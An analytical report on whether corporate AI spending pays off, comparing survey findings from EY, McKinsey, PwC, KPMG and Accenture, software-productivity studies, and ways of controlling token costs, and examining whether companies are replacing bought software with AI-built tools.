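Whether a return is positive also depends on which costs the respondent counts. If AI saves a company $1.2 million a year and vendors charge $1 million, the return is 20%. Including another $400,000 of staff time for reviewing and retraining lowers the return to −14%. EY has not published how respondents calculated their returns, or whether they calculated them at all.

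An investment in AI can produce a real gain and still be a poor use of money. For example, a company that earns 5% on AI when it could have earned 15% by opening another warehouse still belongs in the 98%.

EY has once asked a harder question, about the effect on the whole company's finances. In EY's *AI-driven productivity is fueling reinvestment over workforce reductions* (2025), 56% of the leaders who had seen a positive return said it had led to significant, measurable improvements in overall financial performance. If about 97% had a positive return that autumn too, that is roughly 54% of all leaders at organizations investing in AI, more than 40 points lower than the share with a positive return.

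### Do bigger spenders earn more?

Leaders at organizations that spend heavily on AI report better results in every wave for which EY has published the comparison.

| Wave | Dividing line | Result | Above the line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 5% of total budget | Positive return in cybersecurity | 81% | 60% |
| Spring 2025 | 5% of total budget | Positive return in cybersecurity | 78% | 49% |
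| Autumn 2025 | $10 million | Significant productivity gains | 71% | 52% |
| Spring 2026 | 25% of total budget | Significant positive return in cybersecurity | 45% | 32% |

EY has changed both the threshold for heavy spending and the outcome it measures, so the table can't show whether heavy spenders' advantage is growing. The gaps themselves are probably real. If heavy spenders made up about a quarter of the 2026 sample, the 13-point gap would exceed sampling error by a few points.

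EY's executives see this as a reason to spend. In 2024 Diasio told CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, that there was "a bit of a learning curve" in getting value from AI. A year later, Whitt Butler, who leads EY's consulting business in the Americas, said that "the magnitude of investment matters".

Practice probably helps, but several other things would produce the same gaps. Companies whose first projects succeed tend to give AI more money, and EY's 2025 release describes good financial results as leading to bigger AI budgets. A company that spends little on AI may not use it in cybersecurity, so it would have no return there to report. An executive who has committed a quarter of the budget to AI also has a personal reason to call it a success.

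Heavy users may also have been doing better before they adopted AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where early adopters had already been producing nearly two standard deviations more code changes than other developers, which would put them in about the top 3% on a bell curve. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have wrongly credited AI with that lead.

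Even if AI spending causes better results, a company shouldn't necessarily spend more. Suppose a company raises its AI spending from $1 million to $20 million and its gain rises from $1.5 million to $21 million. Its profit from AI doubles from $0.5 million to $1 million, and its leaders may well call the return significant. But the extra $19 million in spending added only $0.5 million in profit, a return of less than 3%.

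### Profits, costs and sales

McKinsey ran a survey from 4 May to 8 June 2026, partly overlapping with EY's. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed at least some of their organization's operating profit, measured as earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), to AI. That share was about the same as in 2025, even though the share of AI-using organizations scaling it across the enterprise had risen from 38% to 44%. Only 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and also described its effect as significant.

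McKinsey's 1,719 respondents included middle managers and non-managerial employees, some of whom may not know what affects their company's profit. They were better able to judge their own work, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Many also reported savings in particular departments. For instance, about four in ten respondents whose organizations used AI in supply chain management said it had lowered costs there.

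The accounting and consulting firm PwC asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories how AI had affected their companies' revenue and costs over the previous 12 months, and published the answers in January in its *2026 Global CEO Survey*. AI had brought in additional revenue for 30% and lowered costs for 26%, with 12% reporting both benefits and 56% reporting neither. Another 22% of all respondents said AI had raised their costs, nearly as many as said it had lowered them.

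The lowest figures come from a team that included economists at three central banks. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years, with five possible answers from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. No effect was the answer from 89% of firms, and 91% in the United States. Counting each small effect as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%, the researchers put the average gain at 0.29% over the three years. (An earlier version of the paper, by Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), gives the share reporting no impact as "over 80%".)

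That 89% includes firms that don't use AI. About 69% of the firms did, so if only those firms saw an effect, about 16% of AI users had seen one. The sample also aims to represent the whole economy, so it includes many firms much smaller than those EY's respondents probably work for. The executives expected much larger gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4% overall and more than 2% in the United States. Such forecasts deserve little weight, given how far EY's respondents overestimated their own AI spending.

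The July survey covered by CIO Dive (2026) is Accenture's *Pulse of Change* (2026). Between April and June, Accenture asked 3,000 top executives at organizations with revenue above $500 million how much measurable value they had gained from AI so far. Widespread, sustained value was reported by 23%, down from 32% earlier in the year. CIO Dive described this as value that a company can report to its board, but Accenture uses that phrase for a separate question, in which 55% were confident that their AI agents would deliver such results within a year.

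A nine-point fall is too large to be sampling error in groups of that size. It may not mean that returns fell, because "widespread" gets harder to satisfy as a company takes AI into more departments, and executives may have raised their standards. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) found a rise over a similar period, with 76% of 2,145 leaders saying AI was delivering "meaningful business value", up 12 points in a quarter. McKinsey's figure was level, so the surveys together don't establish a trend.

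| Survey | Respondents | When they answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 534 senior US leaders | April–May 2026 | Any positive return | 98% |
| KPMG | 2,145 leaders in 20 countries | Second quarter of 2026 | Meaningful business value | 76% |
| PwC | 4,454 chief executives | Published January 2026 | Higher revenue, lower costs or both | 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels | May–June 2026 | Some effect on operating profit | 37% |
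| Accenture | 3,000 top executives | April–June 2026 | Widespread, sustained value | 23% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | November 2025–January 2026 | Any effect on sales per employee | 11% |

One company could give almost all of these answers truthfully. Suppose it has sales of $1 billion and an operating profit of $100 million. It spends $2 million on AI for customer service and pays an outside call center $3 million less. Its return is 50%, so it belongs in EY's 98%. Operating profit rises by 1%, which would count towards McKinsey's 37% if the respondent knew about it, but is far below the 5% needed for the top group. Total costs fall by about 0.1%, and a chief executive answering PwC might reasonably call that no change. The value is confined to one department, so it isn't widespread. Sales per employee don't change.

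Wording can't fully explain the different results, because the surveys also cover different countries and kinds of company, and some identify respondents more carefully than others. In the American part of the study by Yotzov and colleagues, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta verify respondents' identities, and respondents aren't paid. The researchers warn that paid online surveys of groups such as executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in research they cite. EY's survey may be one of these paid online surveys.

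The consulting firms have an interest in low figures as well as high ones, because a company that uses AI everywhere without increasing its profit is a promising client. Muqsit Ashraf of Accenture told CIO Dive that the tools produce "local productivity" but don't affect the whole company's profit, and recommended developing a few agents until they produce reportable results. The central bank study doesn't have this conflict of interest, but its answers, like PwC's, predate the jump in agent use in early 2026, so they can't establish whether the spending that alarmed EY's respondents was worthwhile.

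### More code, and somewhat more software

Software development offers better evidence, because companies keep a record of every change to their code. The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged code changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting tokens, and gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes.

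Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of changes the average active developer proposed each month more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with experience. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of use reached in April 2026.

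The size of that effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that builds up over time. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was so favorable to AI. In the company's older code, the gain was only 12% and not clearly different from zero.

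The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Developers built new features as well as doing routine maintenance. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, but reversals per developer rose because developers made many more changes.

But people were checking less of the code. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Reversals are a sign of code that fails quickly, so counting them would not detect code that works today but is expensive to maintain in three years.

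Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while each developer's output rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Claude Code spending per change therefore rose about twelvefold. Total AI spending probably rose less steeply, because these figures exclude Cursor, a rival tool the developers were abandoning at the time.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked later stages of the work, closer to delivery to the customer, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

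| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects the developer worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 30% |

The gains shrink because someone still has to decide what to build, review it, test it and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage of production that gives the two equal weight, the standard formula with that value is

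output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where each quantity starts at 1. If the amount of code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. With unlimited code it would rise by 26%. But if better testing or faster decisions also made the human work 25% more effective, output would rise by 53%. In this example, a company that has already bought plenty of code gains much more from fixing the next step than from buying more tokens. Demirer gave similar advice in an interview with MIT Sloan, telling companies to look at where people spend too much of their time and whether AI can help there.

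The researchers also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without any customers. Many of EY's respondents are building this kind of software.

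### What $1,500 a month has to earn

A company can turn these results into a rough test:

extra useful output needed = yearly AI cost ÷ yearly cost of the developer

A developer who spends $1,500 a month on AI, Uber's cap for one coding tool, spends $18,000 a year. If the developer costs the company $200,000 a year (an assumed figure), AI has to add 9% to their useful output to break even. This assumes the work is worth what the company pays for it. If the work is worth $300,000, 6% is enough.

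| AI spending per developer per month | Per year | Extra useful output needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200, within the typical range at Uber in spring 2026 | $2,400 | 1.2% |
| $856, as at He and colleagues' company in April 2026 | $10,272 | 5.1% |
| $1,500 | $18,000 | 9% |
| $3,000, or two tools at Uber's cap | $36,000 | 18% |

Most of the measured gains are well above 9%, but they count code changes, tasks or releases, some of which are worthless. It is therefore more useful to compare how much of each gain must be valuable for the spending to pay. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports three experiments that gave a random selection of developers an older autocomplete tool. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

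| Measured gain | Size | Part that must be useful to reach 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes, He and colleagues' main estimate | 46% | 20% |
| Releases, Demirer and colleagues | 30% | 30% |
| Completed tasks, randomized experiments | 26% | 35% |
| Code changes, He and colleagues' lowest estimate | 14% | 64% |
| Code changes in older code, He and colleagues | 12% | 75% |

If the main estimate is right, the company would still break even if four-fifths of the extra code were useless. This is decent evidence that the spending pays for itself in newer code, especially since He and colleagues' company was paying closer to $900 than $1,500. The evidence is much weaker for older code. He and colleagues also cite a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, though they were using tools from early 2025.

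The token bill also leaves out the time people spend reviewing the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. If reviewing the work of one developer's agents takes a colleague two extra hours in a 40-hour week, that costs another $10,000 a year at the same salary and raises the gain needed to break even from 9% to 14%.

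None of these studies measured whether the extra work was worth doing. Macdonald had trouble connecting Uber's token use to useful features, and the flat use of new apps suggests that other companies have the same problem. An average can also hide waste among the heaviest spenders. A team whose overall gain is well above 9% may include a few people whose last $1,000 a month buys nothing, particularly if their agents keep retrying tasks the agents can't do.

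There is less evidence outside software development, which Demirer and colleagues describe as by far the most advanced use of generative AI. They caution that their estimates may not carry over to other fields. The productivity gain needed to cover token spending can also be higher in those fields. An employee who costs $100,000 a year would have to produce 18% more useful work to cover $1,500 a month in tokens.

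## How do companies control token spending?

A company can also improve its return on AI by paying less for the same work. Most ways of cutting the token bill risk losing some useful work, so the company has to weigh the savings against what it might lose. This is easier if it knows what work it uses tokens for.

### Finding out who uses what

When a company's software calls a model, it can label the request with the team, project and task. Adding up the costs under each label might show that one team's forgotten test agent accounts for a tenth of the bill. In an interview for Estrada's *JPMorgan Chase, Accenture and others are teaming up on a new venture* (2026), J.R. Storment recommends that finance chiefs start with this kind of breakdown. Storment runs the Tokenomics Foundation, a new industry group that works on measuring AI costs.

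Labels don't reduce spending by themselves, and they take work to maintain. Some costs don't belong to any one team. If ten departments use the same agent to search company documents, any division of its fixed costs is partly arbitrary. Employees who see their names next to every request may also stop trying things that might fail.

Labels work only if the vendor reports use in enough detail. Storment warns that seat licenses, prepaid credits and "unlimited" plans hide the link between use and cost, and he advises companies to negotiate contracts that give them access to token-level data.

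### Budgets, caps and limits on access

A budget sets how much a team should spend, while a cap cuts off its use at a fixed amount. Caps like Uber's $1,500 a month for each coding tool are simple and limit the damage from an agent stuck in a loop, but they block useful and wasted tokens alike. Suppose an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour reaches the cap a week early, when another $300 of tokens would have saved eight hours of work. The cap saves $300 in tokens but loses $800 of the engineer's time. It would save $300 without losing any useful work if a colleague's agent were using the tokens to retry a task it can't do.

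Storment therefore prefers budgets based on results to flat limits. This is sensible for companies that can measure results, but many can't yet. Until they can, letting a manager approve exceptions to flat limits will prevent some of the loss, though this takes some of the manager's time.

A limit also has to take effect quickly. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded approved cost limits. An agent that spends $50 an hour around the clock would spend $3,600 in three days. An automatic cut-off would prevent that, but it could also stop an agent halfway through a job, and the company would still have to pay for the unfinished work.

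In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics that EconoTimes covered, 65% of leaders said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. This and Deloitte's finding could both be true, because switching off one faulty agent is a technical step, whereas pausing a department's AI use over its cost may require several managers to agree.

Some companies limit what employees may use AI for. ESG Dive reports that many business leaders who once encouraged staff to use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude now push them towards a narrower set of uses. Other companies limit who may use AI, which can save little when a few people account for most of the cost. In the earlier example of 100 programmers, ten people accounted for $2,000 of the $2,450 in tokens. Excluding the other 90 would cut the bill by only 18%, and none of them could discover a new use for AI. Restricting particular uses is better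 targeted, provided managers know which uses are worth the cost.

### Sending easy tasks to cheaper models

Routers like the ones EY built into its own tools can estimate a task's difficulty in advance, or try a cheap model first and pass the task to a stronger one if the result fails a check.

The price gap can be very large. McKinsey compares GPT-5.5, which in early July 2026 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with an older lightweight model at $0.20 and $1.25. Suppose a company uses AI to answer 100,000 customer emails a month, and each email takes 10,000 input tokens, including instructions and account history, and 2,000 output tokens. The cost per email is

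strong model: 10,000 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.11

cheap model: 10,000 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 + 2,000 × $1.25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0045

If every email goes to the cheap model first and the strong model redoes the failures, the average cost is

cost per email = $0.0045 + failure rate × $0.11

If the cheap model fails 20% of the time, the monthly bill is $2,650, compared with $11,000 for using the strong model throughout. Even if each failed attempt used ten times the usual number of tokens, the bill would rise only to $3,460. Based on token costs alone, trying the cheap model first saves money unless it fails more than 96% of the time.

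Detecting the failures is harder. Software developers can often run automatic tests, but no equivalent test exists for a reply to an angry customer. Suppose 20 of every hundred email replies are wrong and the check catches 18 of them. The other two are sent, and each costs $5 of staff time to correct. For simplicity, the example assumes that the strong model makes no mistakes. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with OpenAI's September prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

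| For 100,000 emails | July prices | September prices |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | $11,000 | $4,000 |
| Cheap model first, all failures caught and redone | $2,650 | $1,000 |
| Cheap model first, 2% of replies wrong at $5 each | $12,430 | $10,920 |

At the July prices, routing saves money overall as long as an undetected mistake costs less than $4.29. At the September prices, the limit is $1.54, which is the cost of less than two minutes of work by an employee who costs $50 an hour. The limit falls because cheaper tokens reduce the savings from routing but not the cost of mistakes.

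Human oversight can also cost more than tokens even when nothing goes wrong. McKinsey estimates that tokens often make up only 20–25% of the variable cost of a bank's customer-service agent, and human oversight 70–75%. At the middle of those ranges, switching to a model that halved the token cost would lower the variable cost by about 11%, but the saving would disappear if the model needed 16% more oversight time. McKinsey therefore recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person's attention. Its figures come from its own analysis, and it notes that tokens cost much more in tasks such as writing code.

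Many technology companies were interested in cheaper models even before the summer's price cuts. KPMG surveyed 100 technology industry leaders in May and early June, and 90% expected access to cheaper but capable technology and models to influence their AI strategy over the next six months, up 40 percentage points in a quarter.

### Using fewer tokens

Prompt caching is the control least likely to make the output worse, because the model still receives all the same text. It cut the input cost by 87% in the earlier example of a fifty-round agent. But the company has to keep the repeated part of its prompts identical and avoid long gaps between calls.

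Shortening the prompt is riskier, because an agent that lacks information it needs can search for longer. This may be why bare user stories raised costs in Smékal's tests. Uber found that removing descriptions of tools an agent doesn't need saves tokens on every call.

McKinsey also lists batching, which can mean handling several items in one request. If each 500-token customer complaint needs the same 3,000 tokens of instructions, twenty separate requests use 70,000 input tokens, while one combined request uses 13,000. But a customer may have to wait until enough complaints arrive to fill a batch, and the model may mix up details from different complaints.

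### Open-weight models and spending commitments

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own or rented machines pays for the machines instead of the tokens. Its cost per token then depends on how busy they are:

cost per million tokens = monthly cost of the machines ÷ millions of tokens processed

Suppose a server costs $20,000 a month and can process 20 billion tokens in that time. A million tokens then costs $1 at full capacity and $20 at 5% of capacity. Usage that low is plausible. In an announcement by the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, the president of Cast AI says his company's research found that businesses use 5% of the capacity of their GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Cast AI sells tools for reducing such waste, so it benefits from reporting a low figure.

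A company can avoid paying for idle machines by buying an open-weight model's output by the token from a cloud provider. The bill is still metered, though usually at a lower price. The model may handle the company's difficult tasks less well wherever it runs. If the company runs the model itself, it also needs engineers to maintain it. Self-hosting therefore suits large, steady workloads of fairly easy tasks, for which the company can keep its machines busy and check the quality in advance.

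In a negotiated commitment, a company keeps its vendor and promises to spend a certain amount in return for a discount. Suppose it pays $85,000 a month for tokens with a list price of $100,000. It saves money if it uses more than $85,000 worth at list price and loses money if it uses less. If better routing then reduces its use to $50,000 worth, it still pays $85,000 a month until the contract ends. A company that expects to cut waste should do so before it commits, or commit only to the amount it will need afterwards. A long commitment also makes it expensive to move to another vendor that cuts its prices.

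### How far the controls have spread

Survey results vary widely on how many companies have AI costs under control, mainly because the questions cover different things. KPMG's spring survey covered 204 leaders at large US companies. The FinOps Foundation's annual survey, *State of FinOps 2026*, published in February, covered 1,192 people who manage technology spending. EY-Parthenon, EY's strategy consulting business, surveyed 1,200 chief executives in August and September, and *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook* (Neely, 2026) summarized the results.

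| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FinOps Foundation | Their team manages AI spending | 98% |
| KPMG, United States | Dashboards for monitoring AI | 66% |
| KPMG, United States | Approval processes | 61% |
| KPMG, United States | Direct controls on tokens or usage | 36% |
| KPMG, United States | A full, real-time view of what AI costs to run | 26% |
| EY-Parthenon | A detailed, real-time view of AI costs and high confidence in the return | 16% |

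The 98% is up from 63% in 2025 and 31% in 2024, but it is weak evidence of how well companies control their spending. The respondents belong to a community of cost specialists, and the question covered what their team manages "today and in the next 12 months", so some may only be planning to start. The respondents' most common request for new software was detailed monitoring of AI spending, including tokens, which suggests that many are responsible for costs they can't yet see clearly.

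KPMG's figures show the same gap. They imply that at least 40% of companies have a dashboard but not a full view of their costs. The share with a full view of their running costs ranges from 54% in technology to 4% in asset management and private equity, with banking at 31%.

EY found that 64% of leaders' organizations monitored tokens and had clear budget limits for them, but only 36% of respondents in KPMG's survey had direct controls on usage. The surveys had different samples. They also measured different things, since a company can set a budget limit without having a control that stops spending at that limit.

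The 16% in the chief executives' survey isn't directly comparable with KPMG's 26%, because it covers only chief executives who had high confidence in the return as well as a detailed view of costs. Another 56% reported reliable information on most costs and reasonable confidence in returns. The remaining 28% have the clearest problem.

KPMG's data shows little sign that controls came with spending cuts. US leaders planned to invest an average of $202 million in AI over the next 12 months, compared with $207 million a quarter earlier. KPMG describes the two figures as level, and with about 200 respondents, a few very large companies could easily account for the 2.4% difference.

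Some companies have also decided against tighter controls. One technology company told the FinOps Foundation that it was limiting controls to avoid slowing innovation. In a separate Deloitte survey of finance executives in 26 countries, covered by ESG Dive, 35% planned to keep managing AI costs as they do now because they expected costs and complexity to "remain modest". That is reasonable for a company with a small bill, because labeling and reviewing every request could cost more in staff time than it saves.

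### A common way to measure AI costs

Even companies with good controls have trouble comparing vendors, because a token isn't a standard unit. Suppose vendor A charges $5 per million input tokens and splits a contract into 10,000 tokens, while vendor B charges $4.50 and splits the same contract into 13,000. Vendor B's price per token is 10% lower, but processing the contract costs 17% more. Output costs are even harder to compare, because models also differ in how many tokens they use for reasoning. Other vendors bill in credits or by the seat, so their invoices may not show token counts.

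The Tokenomics Foundation aims to reduce this confusion. The FinOps Foundation and the Linux Foundation announced plans for it at a conference in June, and Nhem (2026), in *FinOps X 2026 Day 1 Keynote*, listed Google, Microsoft, Oracle and JPMorganChase among the early supporters. The Linux Foundation launched it on 4 August with 30 initial members, among them JPMorganChase, Accenture, IBM, Oracle and SAP. It plans to publish:

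- definitions of the different kinds of token, including input, output, reasoning and cached tokens
- a complete list of the components of AI's cost, in shared terms
- a standard method for calculating the cost of each call to a model
- a framework for relating spending to results
- additions for token costs in FOCUS, an open format for technology bills
- a training course and a professional certificate

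It has also begun work on Big-T, a method for classifying tasks by the complexity of their token and other AI costs before a router assigns them to a model.

A common bill format would save finance departments a lot of tedious work, but it wouldn't make one vendor's token equal to another's. Cost per call is also a poor way to compare agents, because one may finish a job in five calls and another in fifty. McKinsey recommends tracking the full cost of each completed job, including the people involved, which is harder to calculate but more useful. In its illustrative example of opening a bank account, that cost falls from about $50–$150 per customer to about $10–$30 with agents.

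The framework for results will start with the share of work that AI completes without human involvement. That share is easy to count, but an agent that wrongly closes cases would score well on it, so companies would also need to measure quality.

The larger obstacle is that the members named at launch did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose pricing a standard would have to cover, or Microsoft. Several members also sell software or advice for managing technology costs, which gives them a reason to emphasize how confusing those costs are. Storment told Estrada that token prices had leveled off after falling heavily from 2023 to 2025, and that new models were getting more expensive. OpenAI's steep cut to Luna's price five days earlier conflicted with that claim, but he was more accurate about the most powerful models.

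### Do controls save money?

The survey by EY and Oxford Economics seems to offer evidence that controls on AI agents help companies save time or money. Among the 6% of organizations with full controls over their agents, 64% of leaders named time or cost savings on individual tasks as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% among the rest. EY's announcement, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), emphasized this link.

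The well-controlled group was only about 105 people, but a gap of 25 points is still too large to be sampling error. However, EconoTimes notes that the results don't show that controls caused the savings. The companies chose their own controls, and those with more experience of agents may have had time both to build controls and to find savings. Companies that had already saved money could also better afford the controls.

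The measures also fit token spending poorly. The controls concern whether agents behave correctly, so a company could have excellent ones without limiting its token use. The savings measure records whether a company named savings as a leading benefit, not how much it saved. A company that saved $10,000 and gained nothing else would be counted, while one that saved $10 million might not be if it valued its new products more.

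KPMG (2026) attributes higher returns on AI to cost controls. In its worldwide survey, 15% of leaders with strong cost visibility reported an established return on AI, compared with 3% of others. But the same survey shows nearly the same gap, 14% to 4%, between companies where the chief executive is accountable for decisions based on AI and companies where the chief executive is not. Both practices could improve returns, but they may simply be signs of a well-managed company.

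None of these surveys measured how much money a particular control saved. McKinsey recommends routing, caching, batching and other controls but gives no measured savings for any of them. Uber's cost per request fell by almost 34%, which is more useful evidence, but Uber made several changes at once and has not shown how much useful work, if any, they prevented.

A company could test whether a control saves money by introducing it in half of its teams, chosen at random, and comparing the full cost of each finished task, including corrections, with the cost in the other half. Caps and routers suit this test because a company can turn them on for one team at a time. The company would also need to count how many tasks each half finished, since a cap can lower the cost per task by discouraging people from attempting difficult ones.

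## Will companies build software instead of buying it?

A company can also pay for its AI by canceling subscriptions to other software and using AI to write replacements. In its July release, EY wrote that cost concerns were "driving a shift away" from off-the-shelf (ready-made) software. EY's results show that building software in-house with AI is very common, but they are much weaker evidence that companies are abandoning bought software or that token costs are the reason.

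| What leaders at organizations investing in AI said | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organization views in-house AI-built software as critical | 91% |
| It has fully deployed or is piloting programs to build such software | 87% |
| Off-the-shelf software no longer meets its specific needs | 76% |
| Per-seat software pricing will become less relevant in their industry within five years | 82% |

These shares cover nearly the whole sample. CFO Brew's *Senior leaders embrace vibe-coding* quotes an EY representative as saying that 99% of respondents came from organizations that had invested in AI. But the 87% includes both companies that run their warehouses on their own software and companies where a few employees are trying out a coding tool. A leader can also find bought software inadequate and keep paying for it.

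### Are token costs the reason?

EY has not published answers about why organizations build their own software. TechInformed noted that the published results do not show that token costs caused the response. Building with AI also uses tokens, so a company worried only about its token bill would have a reason to build less.

Token costs could still indirectly encourage companies to build software. If AI takes up more of a fixed technology budget, the finance chief may look for subscriptions to cancel. A company can also have an agent write an ordinary program, such as one that sorts invoices, and then run it without paying for more tokens. EY could test the first idea by checking whether the organizations with the fastest-growing token bills cancel the most subscriptions.

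EY has given other explanations. In 2025, it said companies emphasized in-house AI because they wanted to stand out from competitors and avoid the "sea of sameness" of popular products. In autumn 2024, EY had already found companies relying more on both off-the-shelf AI platforms and custom in-house systems. The July release calls faster development a primary driver. EY's *Five shifts reshaping the agentic AI economy in 2026* (2026) attributes the upheaval in the software industry to a mismatch between per-seat licenses and agents, which do the work without occupying a seat.

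CFO Brew reports that 31% of leaders named the higher initial cost as a barrier to developing their own software.

### Buying more and building more

According to infoWire.pl, the share of leaders whose organizations focus their AI investment on off-the-shelf products rose from 56% in 2025 to 66% in 2026. This runs counter to the claimed shift from buying software to building it, and it is the only software result that EY's American or Polish release compares with 2025. With about 500 respondents in each wave, the ten-point rise is larger than sampling error would explain.

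In the survey, 66% of leaders said their organization focuses on off-the-shelf AI products, and 76% said off-the-shelf software doesn't meet its needs, so at least 42% must have said both. The two answers are compatible because the first is about AI products and the second is about software in general. For example, a company that buys a ready-made coding agent to write its own programs fits both descriptions.

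What companies build also helps to explain the answers. Among leaders whose organizations have deployed or are piloting in-house development:

- 60% said they were building workflow and productivity tools for particular teams
- 39% were extending existing business software
- 39% were building experimental tools that were not yet widely used
- 33% were replacing existing business software

Most of this work need not take business from software vendors. A tool that turns sales records into a weekly report for one team still needs the system that holds the records. Extending a vendor's product may even make it harder for a company to switch away from it. Since 87% of organizations have such programs or are piloting them, about 29% of all organizations investing in AI are replacing something (0.87 × 0.33). That is close to McKinsey's finding that nearly a third of organizations had skipped a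 software purchase. The share is substantial, but EY's figure includes companies that replaced one minor program as well as those that replaced their accounting system.

Bartosz Pacuszka, an EY partner in Poland, says the key is to combine available technology with a company's own data and skills, and that the choice is no longer simply between buying and building. His description fits the survey results better than the phrase "migration toward custom applications" in the American release.

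### A $40,000 subscription and its replacement

Some small companies have completely replaced major software products. The Information found that within six months, at least five companies with 20 to 70 employees had ended contracts with Salesforce or HubSpot, which sell software for managing customer relationships. These details come from a Chinese summary of its reporting, 李's *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*.

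| Company | What it dropped | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hank AI, medical software, 24 full-time employees | Salesforce, at $40,000 a year | Expects to pay about $500 a year |
| Atonom, a start-up, 45 employees | Salesforce, at $40,000 a year | Expects to pay $1,200 a year |
| Greenleaf Management, real estate, about 55 employees | Salesforce and two property-software contracts | Saves about $100,000 a year and pays about $300 a month for maintenance |
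| Seattle Seawolves, a rugby team, 70 employees | Salesforce and a ticketing system | Cut software spending by about $100,000 |

The small running costs evidently leave out most of the staff time, which makes the savings look larger than they are. Four of the Seawolves' engineers built the team's app in four months. If they worked on it full-time and each cost $200,000 a year, the app cost about $267,000 to build. The savings of $100,000 a year would take more than two and a half years to cover that, not counting maintenance.

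A fairer comparison uses the full yearly cost:

yearly cost of own software = cost to build ÷ years of use + running cost + maintenance

If one developer on the same $200,000 needs two months and $1,500 of tokens a month to replace a $40,000 subscription like Hank AI's, the replacement would cost about $36,300 to build, or $12,100 a year over three years.

| Yearly cost | Subscription | Own software, 4 hours of maintenance a week | Own software, 8 hours of maintenance a week |
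|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $40,000 | – | – |
| Building | – | $12,100 | $12,100 |
| Running | – | $500 | $500 |
| Maintenance | – | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $32,600 | $52,600 |

The replacement saves money if it needs less than about five and a half hours of maintenance a week. Token prices hardly affect the result, since doubling them would add at most $1,500 a year. Software that itself relies on agents would be an exception, because it could cost far more than $500 a year to run.

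Bought software takes staff time too. Greenleaf had employed one person full-time and paid an outside consultant to look after its Salesforce account. If the subscription in the example also needed four hours of work a week, it would cost $60,000 a year, and the replacement would be much cheaper. If it needed no such work and the vendor cut its price by 20% to keep the customer, it would cost $32,000, slightly less than the more easily maintained replacement. Some companies may therefore get a lower price because they could build a replacement, even if they never do.

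By this calculation, large companies should gain most, because subscription fees grow with the number of users while the cost of building grows much more slowly. But a large company's software usually connects to more systems, and more people are stuck when it fails. The French drug company Sanofi, which has about 75,000 employees, is reducing its use of ServiceNow, whose software handles internal requests such as reports of broken equipment. Sanofi wants to move 80% of the work now done by ServiceNow, other software and outsourcing firms, and to save at least $10 million a year. Its chief digital officer acknowledged considerable resistance within his own team. Sanofi is both building and buying. It writes its agents with Claude Code and Cursor, and combines them with software from a start-up, Elementum, and data stored with another vendor, Snowflake.

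### What slows in-house projects

In EY's survey, 72% of leaders said that problems with in-house AI-built software were slowing their organization's progress. The barriers they named were:

| Barrier | Share |
|---|---|
| Shadow IT, or applications that employees create without the IT department's approval | 34% |
| Compliance with regulations, and governance | 33% |
| Cybersecurity | 32% |
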